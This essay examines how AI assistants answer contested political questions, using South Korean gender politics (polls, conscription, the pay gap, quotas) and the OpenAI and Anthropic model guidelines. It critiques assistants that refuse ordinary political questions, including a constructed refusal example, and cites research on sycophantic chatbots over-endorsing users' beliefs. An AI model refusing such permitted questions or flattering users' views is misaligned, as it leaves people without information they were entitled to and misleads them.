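# How AI assistants should answer political questions when a country is divided

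## A country divided over gender politics: the South Korean case

People all over the world put political questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are chat programs that run on large language models. A company that serves many countries needs a rule for answering these questions. A rule of following local norms, which would adapt answers about drinking, burial or school prayer to the place where the user lives, fails on contested questions. These are questions on which large groups in one country disagree because of their values, even where they accept the same facts. The country then has at least two sets of norms, and an assistant that follows one breaks with the other.

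South Korean gender politics is an unusually clear case. Suppose a user in Seoul asks, in Korean, whether the country is structurally unfair to women. The polling company Hankook Research has asked 1,000 adults a related question every year since 2021, namely whether Korean society is a better place to live for women or for men. Its report on perceptions of gender equality, *우리 사회 양성평등 인식 진단* (2026), found that 34% answered women, 29% answered men and 37% saw no difference. Young men and women are much more divided than these totals suggest. Among women aged 18 to 29, 68% said that society is better for men and 7% that it is better for women. Among men the same age, 12% said that it is better for men and 55% that it is better for women. These subgroups are small (72 women and 78 men), so each figure could be off by about eleven points, but sampling error of that size cannot explain the 56-point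 gap between the young women and young men who said that society is better for men. Men and women over sixty hardly differ in their answers.

Thinking that a country is better for one sex to live in is not quite the same as thinking it is structurally unfair, and young men and women do not hold exactly opposite views. When Hankook Research asked how much gender equality the country has, 59% of women under thirty said the level was low. Among young men, 38% said it was low and 29% said it was high. So a fair number of young men think both that women have it easier and that equality is poor.

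### The split at the ballot box

Young South Koreans of both sexes used to lean towards progressive parties. *"Gender wars" and populist politics in South Korea* (Jung, 2024) recounts how that changed in the 2022 presidential election. The conservative People Power Party courted men in their twenties, known as *idaenam*, and its candidate, Yoon Suk-yeol, won narrowly. Yoon's impeachment and removal led to a snap election in June 2025. Lee Jun-seok, who had broken with Yoon and founded the smaller conservative Reform Party, came first only among men in their twenties.

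The broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS run a joint exit poll at these elections. Geum reported the 2022 results in *The Choice of the 20s*, Asia Economy's *Exit Polls Show Lee Jaemyung's Landslide* covered 2025, and Kim Do-yoon of *The Herald Business* covered the local elections of 3 June 2026. The table combines the results for the People Power Party and the Reform Party where both stood.

| Voters under 30, exit polls (%) | Men, conservative | Men, Democratic Party | Women, conservative | Women, Democratic Party | Reported by |
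|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 presidential | 58.7 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 58.0 | Geum |
| 2025 presidential | 74.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 58.1 | Asia Economy |
| 2026 local | 59.0 | 33.0 | 27.9 | 66.4 | Kim |

The 2026 row deserves some caution because the poll diverged significantly from the actual count. Election law bars pollsters from questioning early voters, and analysts cited in The Herald Business' *People Power Party wins Seoul, Busan Buk-gap* also blamed "shy conservatives" who would not tell an interviewer how they had voted. Such errors shift the level of each party's support, but they are much less likely to create a difference of some thirty points between men and women of the same age.

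### What the two sides disagree about

Many young men would begin their case with conscription. South Korea drafts only men, and nearly all of them must serve for a year and a half or more at some point between the ages of 18 and 35. Until 1999, veterans who sat public service exams received bonus points of up to 5%. The Constitutional Court then struck the bonus down in a case led by feminist groups, and Jung treats the ruling as the moment when the quarrel escalated. The men argue, roughly, that the state takes a long stretch out of their lives just as they are competing for qualifications and first jobs, that the women they compete with lose no such time, and that the state has withdrawn what many men regarded as their compensation. Defenders of the ruling can answer that almost no woman could earn the bonus. Chan adds in *Gender politics and right-wing politics clash in South Korea* that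 employers rarely penalise men for their service the way they penalise women for career breaks spent on care.

South Koreans disagree about what causes the gender pay gap. Chan puts the gap at 31.2% for 2022, the largest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and notes that women held 22.1% of managerial posts even though they are more likely than men to go on to higher education. People who call the unfairness structural mean that employers expect women to do the caring at home, and so are more reluctant to hire them and slower to promote them. A 25-year-old man can accept these figures and still doubt that they describe his generation, because they include people who started work decades ago. Chan reads that doubt as a failure to see barriers he does not face, though the man would say he is describing what he sees.

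The same disagreement extends to quotas in hiring. Global Voices' *Are 'hyper-meritocracy' and feminist backlash driving South Korean young men to the right?* reports on a survey of over 2,000 voters by Hankook Research and the news magazine *Sisa IN* after the June 2025 election. Among those aged 18 to 29, 71% of men disagreed with a gender quota for high public positions and 63% of women agreed with it. Supporters think a quota corrects a selection process that already favours men, while opponents think the quota itself is unfair. The objection has force in a country where university places and jobs depend so much on standardised tests. Some of the dispute is also about merit, and the objection extends beyond quotas for women. Only about 47% of men in their twenties and thirties supported the existing quota for disabled people, compared with 71% of women in their twenties.

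The gender ministry has become a symbol for both camps. Kim Dae-jung's government set it up in 2001 as the Ministry of Gender Equality, and it is now called the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family in English. Its defenders see it as the part of the state responsible for addressing the disparities above, while its critics ask why the state should have a ministry that they believe serves one sex. Yoon campaigned on abolishing it and told voters that structural sexism no longer existed. The Democratic Party, which controlled the legislature, blocked the plan. In February 2024 Yoon accepted the minister's resignation and named no successor, as the American broadcaster OPB's *Elections reveal a growing gender divide across South Korea* (2024) reported, but the ministry outlasted his presidency. Because a winning presidential candidate campaigned on an answer to the imagined user's question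 about structural unfairness, an assistant that simply answers "yes" or "no" repeats one camp's platform.

Koreans also disagree about what the word "feminism" means. According to Jung, the general public seldom used it before the mid-2010s. In January 2015 a teenage boy wrote on Twitter that he wanted to join Islamic State because he hated feminists, and the word rose quickly in the search rankings. That same year women founded the online group Megalia, whose members took insults from men's forums and turned them back on men, a tactic they called mirroring. Supporters considered this satire, while critics considered it hatred of men. In 2016 a man murdered a young woman in a public toilet near Gangnam station in Seoul, and afterwards said that women had ignored him. Women gathered at the station to mourn her and said she was killed because of her sex, while many young men attributed the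 murder to the killer's mental illness. A woman who says "feminism" may therefore mean an explanation of why her pay and safety are worse than a man's, while a man who says it may be thinking of Megalia. In a 2021 *Sisa IN* survey that OPB cites, over 66% of men in their twenties counted feminists among the people they could not accept.

Even careful wording can offend people. Hankook Research asked whether women are a *sahoejeok yakja*, a "socially weak" or disadvantaged group. Among people under thirty, 67% of women and 23% of men agreed, and 56% of the men found the expression itself unpleasant. When the expression was applied to men, 76% of the young women objected. In a companion report on the conflict and how people talk about it, Hankook Research's *우리 사회 젠더갈등 심각성 인식과 성차별 경험, 젠더갈등 담론에 대한 인식* (2026), 64% of women under thirty thought that women get excessive blame in these arguments,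 and 60% of men thought the same about men. At least 70% of each group said that the media and some online communities exaggerate the problem.

That suspicion extends to writing intended as analysis. Jung and Chan both attribute young men's anger largely to misogyny and a crisis of masculinity, an explanation few of those men would accept. A reader complained beneath the Global Voices article that it spends more than 2,000 words on their anger without mentioning military service. The complaint is accurate, and someone who checked only the article's statements would have missed the omission.

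### Why a left-right scale misses much of this

A poll for Seoul National University and the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* placed respondents on a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more conservative views. Men in their twenties averaged 5.42 and women 4.64, the widest gap of any age group, according to the South China Morning Post's *Young South Korean men and women deeply divided on politics, survey shows* (2025). The midpoint is 5.5, so the average young man looks moderate on this scale, very slightly left of centre, even though in the same year seven in ten men of about his age rejected gender quotas and three in four voted for a conservative.

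In *균열의 재구성*, a study of the ideological landscape of the 2025 election, Koo (2025) analysed voters' answers to many policy questions using item response theory, a statistical method that infers a person's underlying position from a pattern of answers. Koo allowed for more than one dimension and found two independent ones, one for the economy and national security and the other for social and cultural matters. Voters for the two big parties differed mainly on the first, with a good deal of overlap in the middle. Lee Jun-seok's voters clustered at the centre on the first dimension but were markedly conservative on the second, which is also where young voters were most divided. Averaging the two dimensions into a single score hides much of this pattern.

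Party is also a loose guide to where people stand on these disputes, as voters in their forties show best. In the 2026 exit poll, 68.7% of the men and 70.2% of the women voted Democratic. Yet in the Hankook Research survey a few months earlier, 50% of women in their forties said that society is better for men, and only 15% of men in their forties agreed. The disagreement therefore extends beyond people in their twenties, though it is sharpest among them and splits the vote so visibly only among the young. Party preference also varies between local contests. Kim reports that women in their thirties preferred the conservative candidate for Seoul mayor by nearly eleven points, while women of that age nationwide voted Democratic by almost two to one. *Understanding gender inequality through the lens of gendered sentiment* (Kim, Kang and Lee, 2025) also found that being conservative affects men's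 support for gender equality more strongly than women's. Asking a Korean about a particular dispute is safer than inferring their position from party or ideology.

The United States also has a gender gap among young voters. Roughly half of men aged 18 to 29 voted for Donald Trump in 2024, while 61% of young women voted for Kamala Harris, according to The Jakarta Post's *How a Gen Z gender divide is reshaping democracy* (2025). But most contested questions there divide along party lines, so checking whether an answer is closer to the Democrats or the Republicans covers much of what people disagree about. In Germany, half a dozen parties compete for seats and govern in coalitions, so "both sides" has no obvious meaning, but the parties' programmes give researchers a list of positions to compare. The Korean gender dispute gives researchers less to measure answers against than either country's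 party system does. The dispute is also large, with a greater ideological distance between young women and young men than in many other countries, according to Hannah Kim (2026).

### Where an assistant's answer comes from

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, and the model picks up Korean together with whatever Korean news sites and forums contain about conscription or feminism. At this stage it can continue a text in almost any voice. Further training gives it a settled way of answering, and much of that training rests on people's ratings. Raters whom the developer has hired read two answers to one question and mark the better one. From many such comparisons the developer fits a second program, a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the chance that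 a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and the developer then adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

An invented example shows how this can affect a contested question. In answer A the assistant agrees that Korean society is structurally unfair to women, in answer B it denies this, and every rater picks the answer that matches their own view. If 60 out of 100 raters pick A, its fitted score is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The scores don't record who the other 40 were or how strongly they objected. Training then pushes the model towards A, and if the push is strong enough, the model gives A nearly every time, even though 40% of raters preferred B. If most raters had held the opposite view, B would win. Real training is more complicated, because developers give raters written guidelines,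 which may tell them to reward balance on politics, and also use language models to grade answers against written principles. But the people who choose the raters and write the guidelines may not know the background to a Korean question, such as the 1999 ruling.

Developers, and companies that build products on their models, can also steer a model without training it. They can do this with a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. A Korean newspaper could use one to instruct its assistant to set out each side's case on gender policy. A campaign group could instruct the same model to argue for the group's own position, and the two products would then answer the same question differently.

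Most people who type a question into a phone have given no such instructions, so they get the default answer, which is what an assistant says when nobody has told it which viewpoint or format to use. When asked about structural unfairness, the assistant might take no side, lay out the main cases, favor one of them, or refuse. It is also refusing if it politely replies that gender is a sensitive topic in Korea, that opinions differ and that dialogue matters, but tells the user nothing new about conscription, pay or quotas.

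## The arguments for neutrality, balance, refusal and taking a side

The answer to "Is Korean society structurally unfair to women?" depends partly on facts that anyone can look up and partly on what a person values. An assistant can state a wage statistic or a law plainly without taking a side on fairness, so it helps to separate facts from values before comparing policies.

### Facts and values in the Korean question

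Anyone can check the pay gap, though its size depends on the measure. The median woman in full-time work earned 29% less than the median man in 2024, against an OECD average of about 10%, according to The Korea Times' *Public sector gender pay gap falls below 20% for 1st time* (2026). In 2025 the gap in average pay was 29.3% at companies required to disclose wages and 19% at public institutions. Financial News' *Working the Same Month, Yet Men Earn 4.39 Million Won* (2026) adds that women's average monthly wage was 35% below men's, but their hourly wage was 26% below, probably because many women move into part-time work. These figures are consistent because they cover different workers and different kinds of pay, but a writer can make the gap look big or small by choosing 35% or 19%.

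The law is more straightforward. Asia Economy quotes the article of the Military Service Act that requires men to serve and lets women volunteer. In September 2023 all nine judges of the Constitutional Court upheld it. The Korea Times' *Constitutional court upholds male-only conscription* (2023) reports that they based the decision on differences in physical capability between men and women as groups, and on the fact that very few of the seventy-odd countries with conscription draft women. The judges added that the falling birth rate might eventually force the country to consider drafting women or relying on volunteers. A man can accept that the draft is constitutional and still think it unfair.

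Why women earn less is also a factual question, but a much harder one. Men at public institutions had worked there for 10.6 years on average and women for 8.7, so length of service may explain some of the gap. But the underlying cause would still be unclear, because women may leave early when employers or families push them out. The OECD's *Reaching equal pay* (2025) attributes persistent gaps, in Korea and elsewhere, both to individual choices and to "structural barriers". Human Rights Watch's *Systemic age and gender discrimination against women at work* (2026) goes further, calling the Korean gap systemic and denying that women's competence or skills explain it.

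Even if economists settled all of that, Koreans could still disagree about the answer, because "structural" can mean any lasting disadvantage that comes from how a society organises work and family, or only that institutions treat equally qualified people differently. A woman who gives up a job because nobody else will look after her child has suffered structural unfairness in the broad sense, but perhaps not in the narrow one. People who agree on the definition must then decide whether men's military service offsets women's lost pay or is a separate wrong, and statistics cannot settle that question.

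### Why no answer is completely neutral

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no assistant can fully achieve it. An assistant that stays silent helps whichever side is already stronger. One that looks for the middle takes a moderate position, which is still a political one. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know a developer's intentions. Training texts and human raters also have leanings, and because a model's word choice is partly random, one that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

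These arguments show that no answer is neutral in every sense at once, but not that all answers are equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. The argument that silence favours the stronger side is also hard to apply in Korea, because the two camps won't agree on which side is stronger. Someone looking at wages and managerial posts will say men are, and a 20-year-old conscript may well disagree.

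Fisher and colleagues list eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality. The table applies each of them to the Korean question.

| Technique | What would happen with the Korean question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The assistant offers something related, such as the history of the gender ministry | The user is no closer to an answer, and the chosen fact may hint at a view |
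| Reasonable pluralism | The assistant sets out every reasonable view | Answers get long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The assistant gives a slanted answer and labels it as such | The answer can persuade people despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same answer | The shared answer may itself lean |
| Reflective neutrality | The assistant mirrors the user's own view | Users become more set in their beliefs |
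| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Users who know of a bias may still follow it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Rival assistants with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers, or only ever use one assistant |

Fisher and colleagues grade the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None passes on all five, and uniform neutrality does best, with four. But uniform neutrality requires only consistency, so an assistant that answered "yes" to every Korean who asked would qualify.

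### Refusing, or giving only the facts

A company with hundreds of millions of users has a decent reason to refuse. If its model leans slightly, a huge number of people get the same slight push, and no voter gave the company that influence. Users also rarely misunderstand a refusal. This is a constructed example:

> Gender is a sensitive subject in Korea, and people hold many opinions about it. I can't take a position or discuss it in detail. You may want to consult a range of sources.

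Women who think society is unfair to them could fairly object that, by refusing to answer, the assistant has treated a documented pay gap as a difference of opinion. Young men who feel that nobody takes conscription seriously would see a refusal as another example. Fisher and colleagues add that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning what their rights are, and that a model which refuses mostly one side's questions becomes biased overall. A defender of refusal can reply that the assistant need only withhold its verdict, and can still explain the law and the numbers. That is sensible, but it replaces refusal with a policy of reporting the facts on which both camps agree.

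The case for reporting only facts is that adults can draw their own conclusions and can check every sentence. A constructed answer of this kind might read:

> In 2024 the median woman in full-time work in South Korea earned 29% less than the median man, while the average gap in the OECD was about 10%. Military service is compulsory only for men, and the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld this in 2023. In a 2026 poll, 34% of adults said society is a better place to live for women, 29% said for men and 37% saw no difference.

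All of this is true, but both sides could still object to the choice of facts. Women might complain that the answer gives the size of the pay gap but no cause, which lets a reader suppose women simply chose lower pay. Men might complain that it starts with the pay gap, leaves out hours, occupation and length of service, and then dismisses conscription by citing a court.

Facts also change minds. *Correcting Misperceptions Across Contexts* (Go, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people in Japan and South Korea receive accurate information about gender inequality. It argues that attitudes are more likely to change in South Korea because of the issue's political prominence and the information people already have around them. A list of agreed facts could therefore move South Korean opinion in one direction. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues,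 2026) answers this worry well by pointing out that an assistant that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. So a true and relevant fact isn't biased just because it persuades. The choice of facts can still be biased, but an assistant can reduce this problem by giving more than one measure of the gender gap and explaining why they differ. That still doesn't help the user with the part of the question about unfairness.

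### Presenting the sides

A balanced answer does address it. John Stuart Mill argued that people should engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", and Stray and colleagues build on that. They also borrow a practical argument from conflict mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep people on both sides trusting the same source. Among the possible answers they would choose the one with maximum equal approval, meaning that opposing groups approve of it equally and as highly as both can. Here is a constructed balanced answer:

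> Koreans disagree about this, partly because they use "structural" in different ways. Many who say yes argue that employers expect women to do most of the caring at home, and so hire and promote them less. They see the 29% pay gap as the result. Many who say no argue that this figure mixes generations and occupations, that young women now compete on equal terms, and that the state conscripts only young men, for a year and a half or more. Research comparing men and women in the same jobs can settle part of the disagreement. How to weigh conscription against lost pay depends on your values.

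A woman could fairly object that conscription has no bearing on how employers treat her, and that the assistant has presented the OECD's conclusion about structural barriers as merely something "many" people argue. A man could object that the answer only considers whether women are disadvantaged, when he thinks men are worse off. That view extends beyond internet forums. President Lee Jae-myung has suggested that women's strong results in civil service exams are evidence of structural discrimination against men. The column *Korea's search for gender discrimination against men* (2025), in The Korea Times, rejects this reading and argues that women turn to public service because other employers treat them worse.

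Some people will complain whatever the assistant writes. Stray and colleagues cite research on the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Complaints from both camps therefore don't prove that an answer is balanced or unbalanced. The content of the complaints is a better guide. The man, for example, points out a missing argument, which the assistant could supply in one more sentence.

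### Which views count as reasonable

No answer can include every view, so someone has to set a limit. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, took the idea of the Overton window from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. They call an answer correct if it is possible to verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. For a question *x*, the window is

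W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to *x* covers everything in W(x) and nothing outside it. To find the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers together and keeping those above some minimum level of support. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to write such answers directly, but developers still have to decide where the window ends.

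The outcome in Korea depends on whose support counts. Take the poll question about which sex society is better for, and suppose that a view needs 20% support. Across all adults, the three possible answers pass easily. Now require 20% among young women and also among young men. Only "no difference" survives, with 26% of women and 33% of men under thirty. The view that society is better for women fails because just 7% of the young women hold it, and the view that it is better for men fails because just 12% of the young men do. The stricter rule would exclude what most people in each group believe. (This is only a rough test, as the subgroups are small and people can find a view reasonable without sharing it. A proper survey would ask Koreans which views they consider reasonable.)

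The word "or" in Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer lets a view qualify simply because many people hold it. A woman who thinks the pay data rule out the claim that society favours women will object that the claim qualifies only on those grounds. A man who thinks "structural discrimination" is ideology will say the same about her view. The definition admits both. On a contested question, that seems better than telling half of a generation that its view is beyond discussion. But it doesn't follow that every factual claim made in support of a view deserves a place.

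An assistant can avoid most false balance, which means presenting a weak claim as though it were as credible as a strong one, by separating factual claims from value judgments. Somebody who says that Korean women earn as much as men is wrong, and an assistant should say so. Somebody who accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is unfair is making a value judgment. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. On the Korean question, an assistant should distinguish how certain researchers are about a cause of the gap from how many people hold a particular value. People also sometimes allege false balance only because they hold a strong opinion. In Stray and colleagues' study, one American who read a balanced answer on school vouchers, an ordinary policy dispute, complained that there were no two sides to consider because supporters of vouchers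 "are wrong".

### Sides, small groups, rights and words

Stray and colleagues propose deciding which positions to include by how many people hold them, using a method called proportionally representative clustering. For a chosen number of positions, *k*, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With *k* = 3, the threshold is a third. In the Korean poll, 34% thought society better for women and 37% saw no difference, so both groups would qualify, but the 29% who thought it better for men, a view most young women hold, would have no guarantee. With *k* = 4, the threshold falls to a quarter and all three groups qualify, so a technical setting that few users would ever hear about could decide whether the answer includes the opinion of most young women.

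Headcounts are a fair way to choose which opinions to include but a poor way to choose facts, because some groups are too small to meet any sensible threshold. Korean golf caddies would hardly register in a national poll, and a quarrel between people in their twenties about exams and the draft leaves them out. Their experience is still evidence about how Korean workplaces treat women. Um Mi-shim, a 53-year-old who has worked as a caddy for 27 years, told Human Rights Watch that golfers touched her while they checked the name badge on her jacket. In a 2025 survey, 68% of caddies had experienced sexual assault.

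Other critics reject balance on principle because they think nobody should treat a right as one opinion among several. Fisher and colleagues accept a version of this. When they tested models on 48 statements from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they decided in advance that models should answer directly rather than survey viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, surveyed viewpoints in 68.8% of cases. In Korea, however, both camps appeal to rights. The five men who challenged the draft in 2023 also invoked the right to equality. An assistant can say without hedging that women and men have a right to equal treatment, but Koreans disagree about who is being denied it.

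A related criticism, which Stray and colleagues trace to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, is that treating unequal sides equally keeps them unequal. They reply that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from the shared source, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. Women are half the population, so equal approval wouldn't give them this extra weight. The risk of driving people away is more relevant in Korea, where many young men and women already think the media exaggerate the conflict.

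An answer's wording causes trouble even when its structure is fair. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) sorts users' prompts by political stance. Its coding rules count a loaded presupposition as a stance, and sometimes even a single loaded term such as "climate hoax", but they count an open yes/no question as neutral. So the Korean question is neutral under these rules, while "Why is Korean society so unfair to women?" is not. Some young men would still say that "structurally" is the other side's word. An assistant can't simply borrow each side's preferred words either. Hankook Research found that 44% of people who agreed that women are "socially weak" disliked the expression. Often the best an assistant can do is describe what happens, for instance that employers promote fewer women, and say whose term it is using when it needs a label, though this makes answers longer. Because the user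 said "structurally", the assistant also has to explain what the word could mean rather than avoid it.

### Following the majority or the user

A foreign company could argue that it has no business judging Korean society and should defer to what most Koreans think. But the majority view depends on the question pollsters ask. The Korea Times (2022) reported that 53.4% of respondents to a 2021 government survey said the country was not an equal society for women. Han's *73% of Women in Their 20s and 29% of Men* gives that survey's split among people in their twenties. An assistant that followed this survey would say that society is unequal for women, which would annoy most young men. When Hankook Research asked about the same subject in 2021, 44% said society was better for men and 27% said it was better for women. By 2026, slightly more people said it was better for women than for men, but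 neither answer had a majority. An assistant that followed the more common answer would have reversed its position, although women still earned far less than men.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a subtler way to follow the population, which they call distributional pluralism, where a model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 people asked which sex has it better, the answers would split roughly as they did in the poll. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a person asking once would get one answer chosen by chance. Telling them how opinion divides would be more informative.

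The case for following the user's own side is stronger. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully reflect a chosen perspective, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. A student who has to defend the gender ministry in a debate should get a good speech for it, and a student on the opposing team should get a good speech against it.

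Taking the user's side works much less well as a default than on request, because the assistant has to guess which side that is. If it assumed that every man under thirty thinks society is better for women, it would be wrong about 45% of them. Even when it guessed correctly, it would tell a brother and sister who disagree opposite things about the same country. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which overly agreeable chatbots endorsed users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted those chatbots more. It is less clear whether people want this in politics. Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, but Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that American Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. The sensible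 limit is for the assistant to argue a side only when the user asks for it.

Ghosh and colleagues would rather change the interface so that several characters with different outlooks answer side by side. A conscript, a mother returning to work and an employer could each respond to the Korean question. Users would no longer hear a single authoritative voice, but a designer would still have to choose the characters and so decide who counts as a side.

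### Giving a reasoned view

People often ask a question because they want a judgement. An assistant that gives one openly, with its reasons, lets the user argue back, which is harder when a lean is hidden in the choice of facts. A constructed example:

> Yes, I think it is, at least in working life. Women earn much less than men on every common measure, and the most convincing explanation is that employers still expect them to do the caring at home. I would not say the same about every part of life, because only men have to serve in the military, and that is a real burden. Someone who gives that burden more weight, or who thinks the pay gap mostly reflects free choices, could reasonably disagree.

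Men could fairly object that the argument depends entirely on the phrase "the most convincing explanation", which the assistant does nothing to support. Women could object that the answer covers only working life. In Hankook Research's companion survey, 76% of women under thirty said that discrimination against women at work was serious, and 69% said the same about the home. An assistant with different training could use the same facts to write an equally fluent "no". Labelling the answer as an opinion is of limited help, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models influence even people who know about the bias.

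Teachers face a similar choice. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, the philosopher Michael Hand argues that they should persuade pupils to accept moral standards that have a sound justification and to reject those that don't. When a standard is controversial, he says, they should explain the arguments and let pupils form their own views. An assistant could treat the parts of the Korean question the same way, stating firmly that the pay gap exists and that employers should not discriminate, while leaving open whether conscription makes up for anything.

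*Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, warns that teachers may mistake a controversial standard for a settled one. Hand gives a ban on homosexual acts as an example of an unjustified standard, but many religious believers would defend such a ban. A developer who makes this mistake could mislead much of a country rather than one classroom. On the Korean question, developers are most likely to make it about the causes of the pay gap, where one might treat the OECD's explanation as established and another might present it as one side's case.

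## What developers and governments tell assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a long document describing how their models should behave. Both companies ask for roughly balanced answers to contested questions. They give much less guidance on how to find that balance in a particular country, and some of their examples come from American arguments that don't closely match the Korean one.

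### OpenAI's objective point of view

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), has a rule on taking an objective point of view. On factual questions, the model should follow the evidence from reliable sources. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* for those updates mention no change to this rule, though the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

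Whether Korean society is structurally unfair to women is both a factual and a moral question, so a model has to separate the two parts before it can apply the rule. It then has to decide how much space to give each side. OpenAI asks for the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict, and OpenAI doesn't specify which takes priority. It also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, which matters in Korea because a view can be common among adults in general and rare among young women. Evidential support is no easier to apply. The argument that conscription offsets lost pay is mostly about fairness, so a model that judged it by the number of supporting studies would give it very little space.

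OpenAI makes an exception for questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. It tells its model to just say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The exception is sensible, but it doesn't help when many people on each side of a dispute think their own answer is obvious.

Several of the Spec's worked examples are set in the United States, including those on affirmative action and average SAT scores by ethnicity. Affirmative action is the closest to a Korean gender quota. In one approved answer, supporters want to make up for historical inequalities, while critics say that favouring people for their group identity is itself discrimination. A model that reused this answer for Korean quotas would get the critics' objection right. But it would leave out conscription and treat discrimination against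 women as historical, when many Korean women say employers still discriminate against them.

In the SAT example, the approved answer lists the scores and then notes that socioeconomic status and access to good education help explain them. To add a similar note about the Korean pay gap, a model would have to choose among causes that Koreans dispute. Many women would read a note that mentioned only length of service as an excuse, while many men would think the model had taken a side if it mentioned only employers' expectations about childcare.

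OpenAI tells models never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising subject endorses the status quo. Fisher and colleagues argue much the same. But in another approved reply to the affirmative action question, the model says it has no opinions, offers to present some perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. That's a reasonable way to open a conversation, but a Korean user who closes the app at that point has learned nothing about quotas. And when a user insists that the model pick a side in an unnamed debate, the model in the approved reply flips an imaginary coin and answers "yes". This is harmless in a silly argument, but on the Korean question a screenshot of that "yes" would look like an endorsement of one camp.

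The Spec also ranks instructions by authority, from root rules at the top, through system, developer and user instructions, to guidelines at the bottom. The objectivity rule has user-level authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), hints in the conversation can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. So the model shouldn't guess from someone's slang that he is a young man and then give him the young men's side of the argument.

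A business building on OpenAI's model can, however, explicitly instruct it to take a political side. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For its own products, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

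### Anthropic's even-handedness

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and less on ranked rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should be seen, "rightly", as fair and trustworthy by people of every political persuasion. The word "rightly" matters because an assistant could please both camps by leaving out every fact that either dislikes. Claude should also stay accurate and comprehensive, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

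That last condition fits the Korean question fairly well, because people disagree both about what causes the pay gap and about how to weigh conscription against it. But it leaves open whose consensus counts. Economists might one day agree on the causes while the public stayed divided, and Claude would then have to decide whether the causes were still a matter of perspective. Askell and colleagues also recognise that what people consider appropriate varies across regions and cultures, but they don't say what Claude should do when a brother and sister in the same flat disagree about it.

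Anthropic tells Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible", but in Korea there is often no neutral term. For example, young women and men disagree about calling women "socially weak", and any substitute that avoids the idea of disadvantage may seem evasive to the women.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists ideal behaviours and a sample of "character traits", which are first-person statements about how Claude should act. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to them. According to one trait, Claude should not express personal opinions on controversial topics, for example abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice. A model could also extend the trait to conscription or the gender ministry. Still, gun control is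 a much bigger issue in American politics than in Korean politics, and Anthropic says its accompanying test focused mainly on the United States.

Two other traits fit Korea poorly. One is that Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. But whether Koreans are conservative or liberal is a poor guide to their views in the gender dispute, so an answer could seem neither conservative nor liberal and still plainly side with young men against young women.

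The other trait has Claude respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. That contrast fits many American disputes naturally, but young Korean men who oppose quotas mostly appeal to merit and equal burdens, so a model that presented them as defenders of tradition would misstate their case. The first thing many of these men complain about is conscription, which was part of the traditional arrangement that put men in the army and women in charge of the home.

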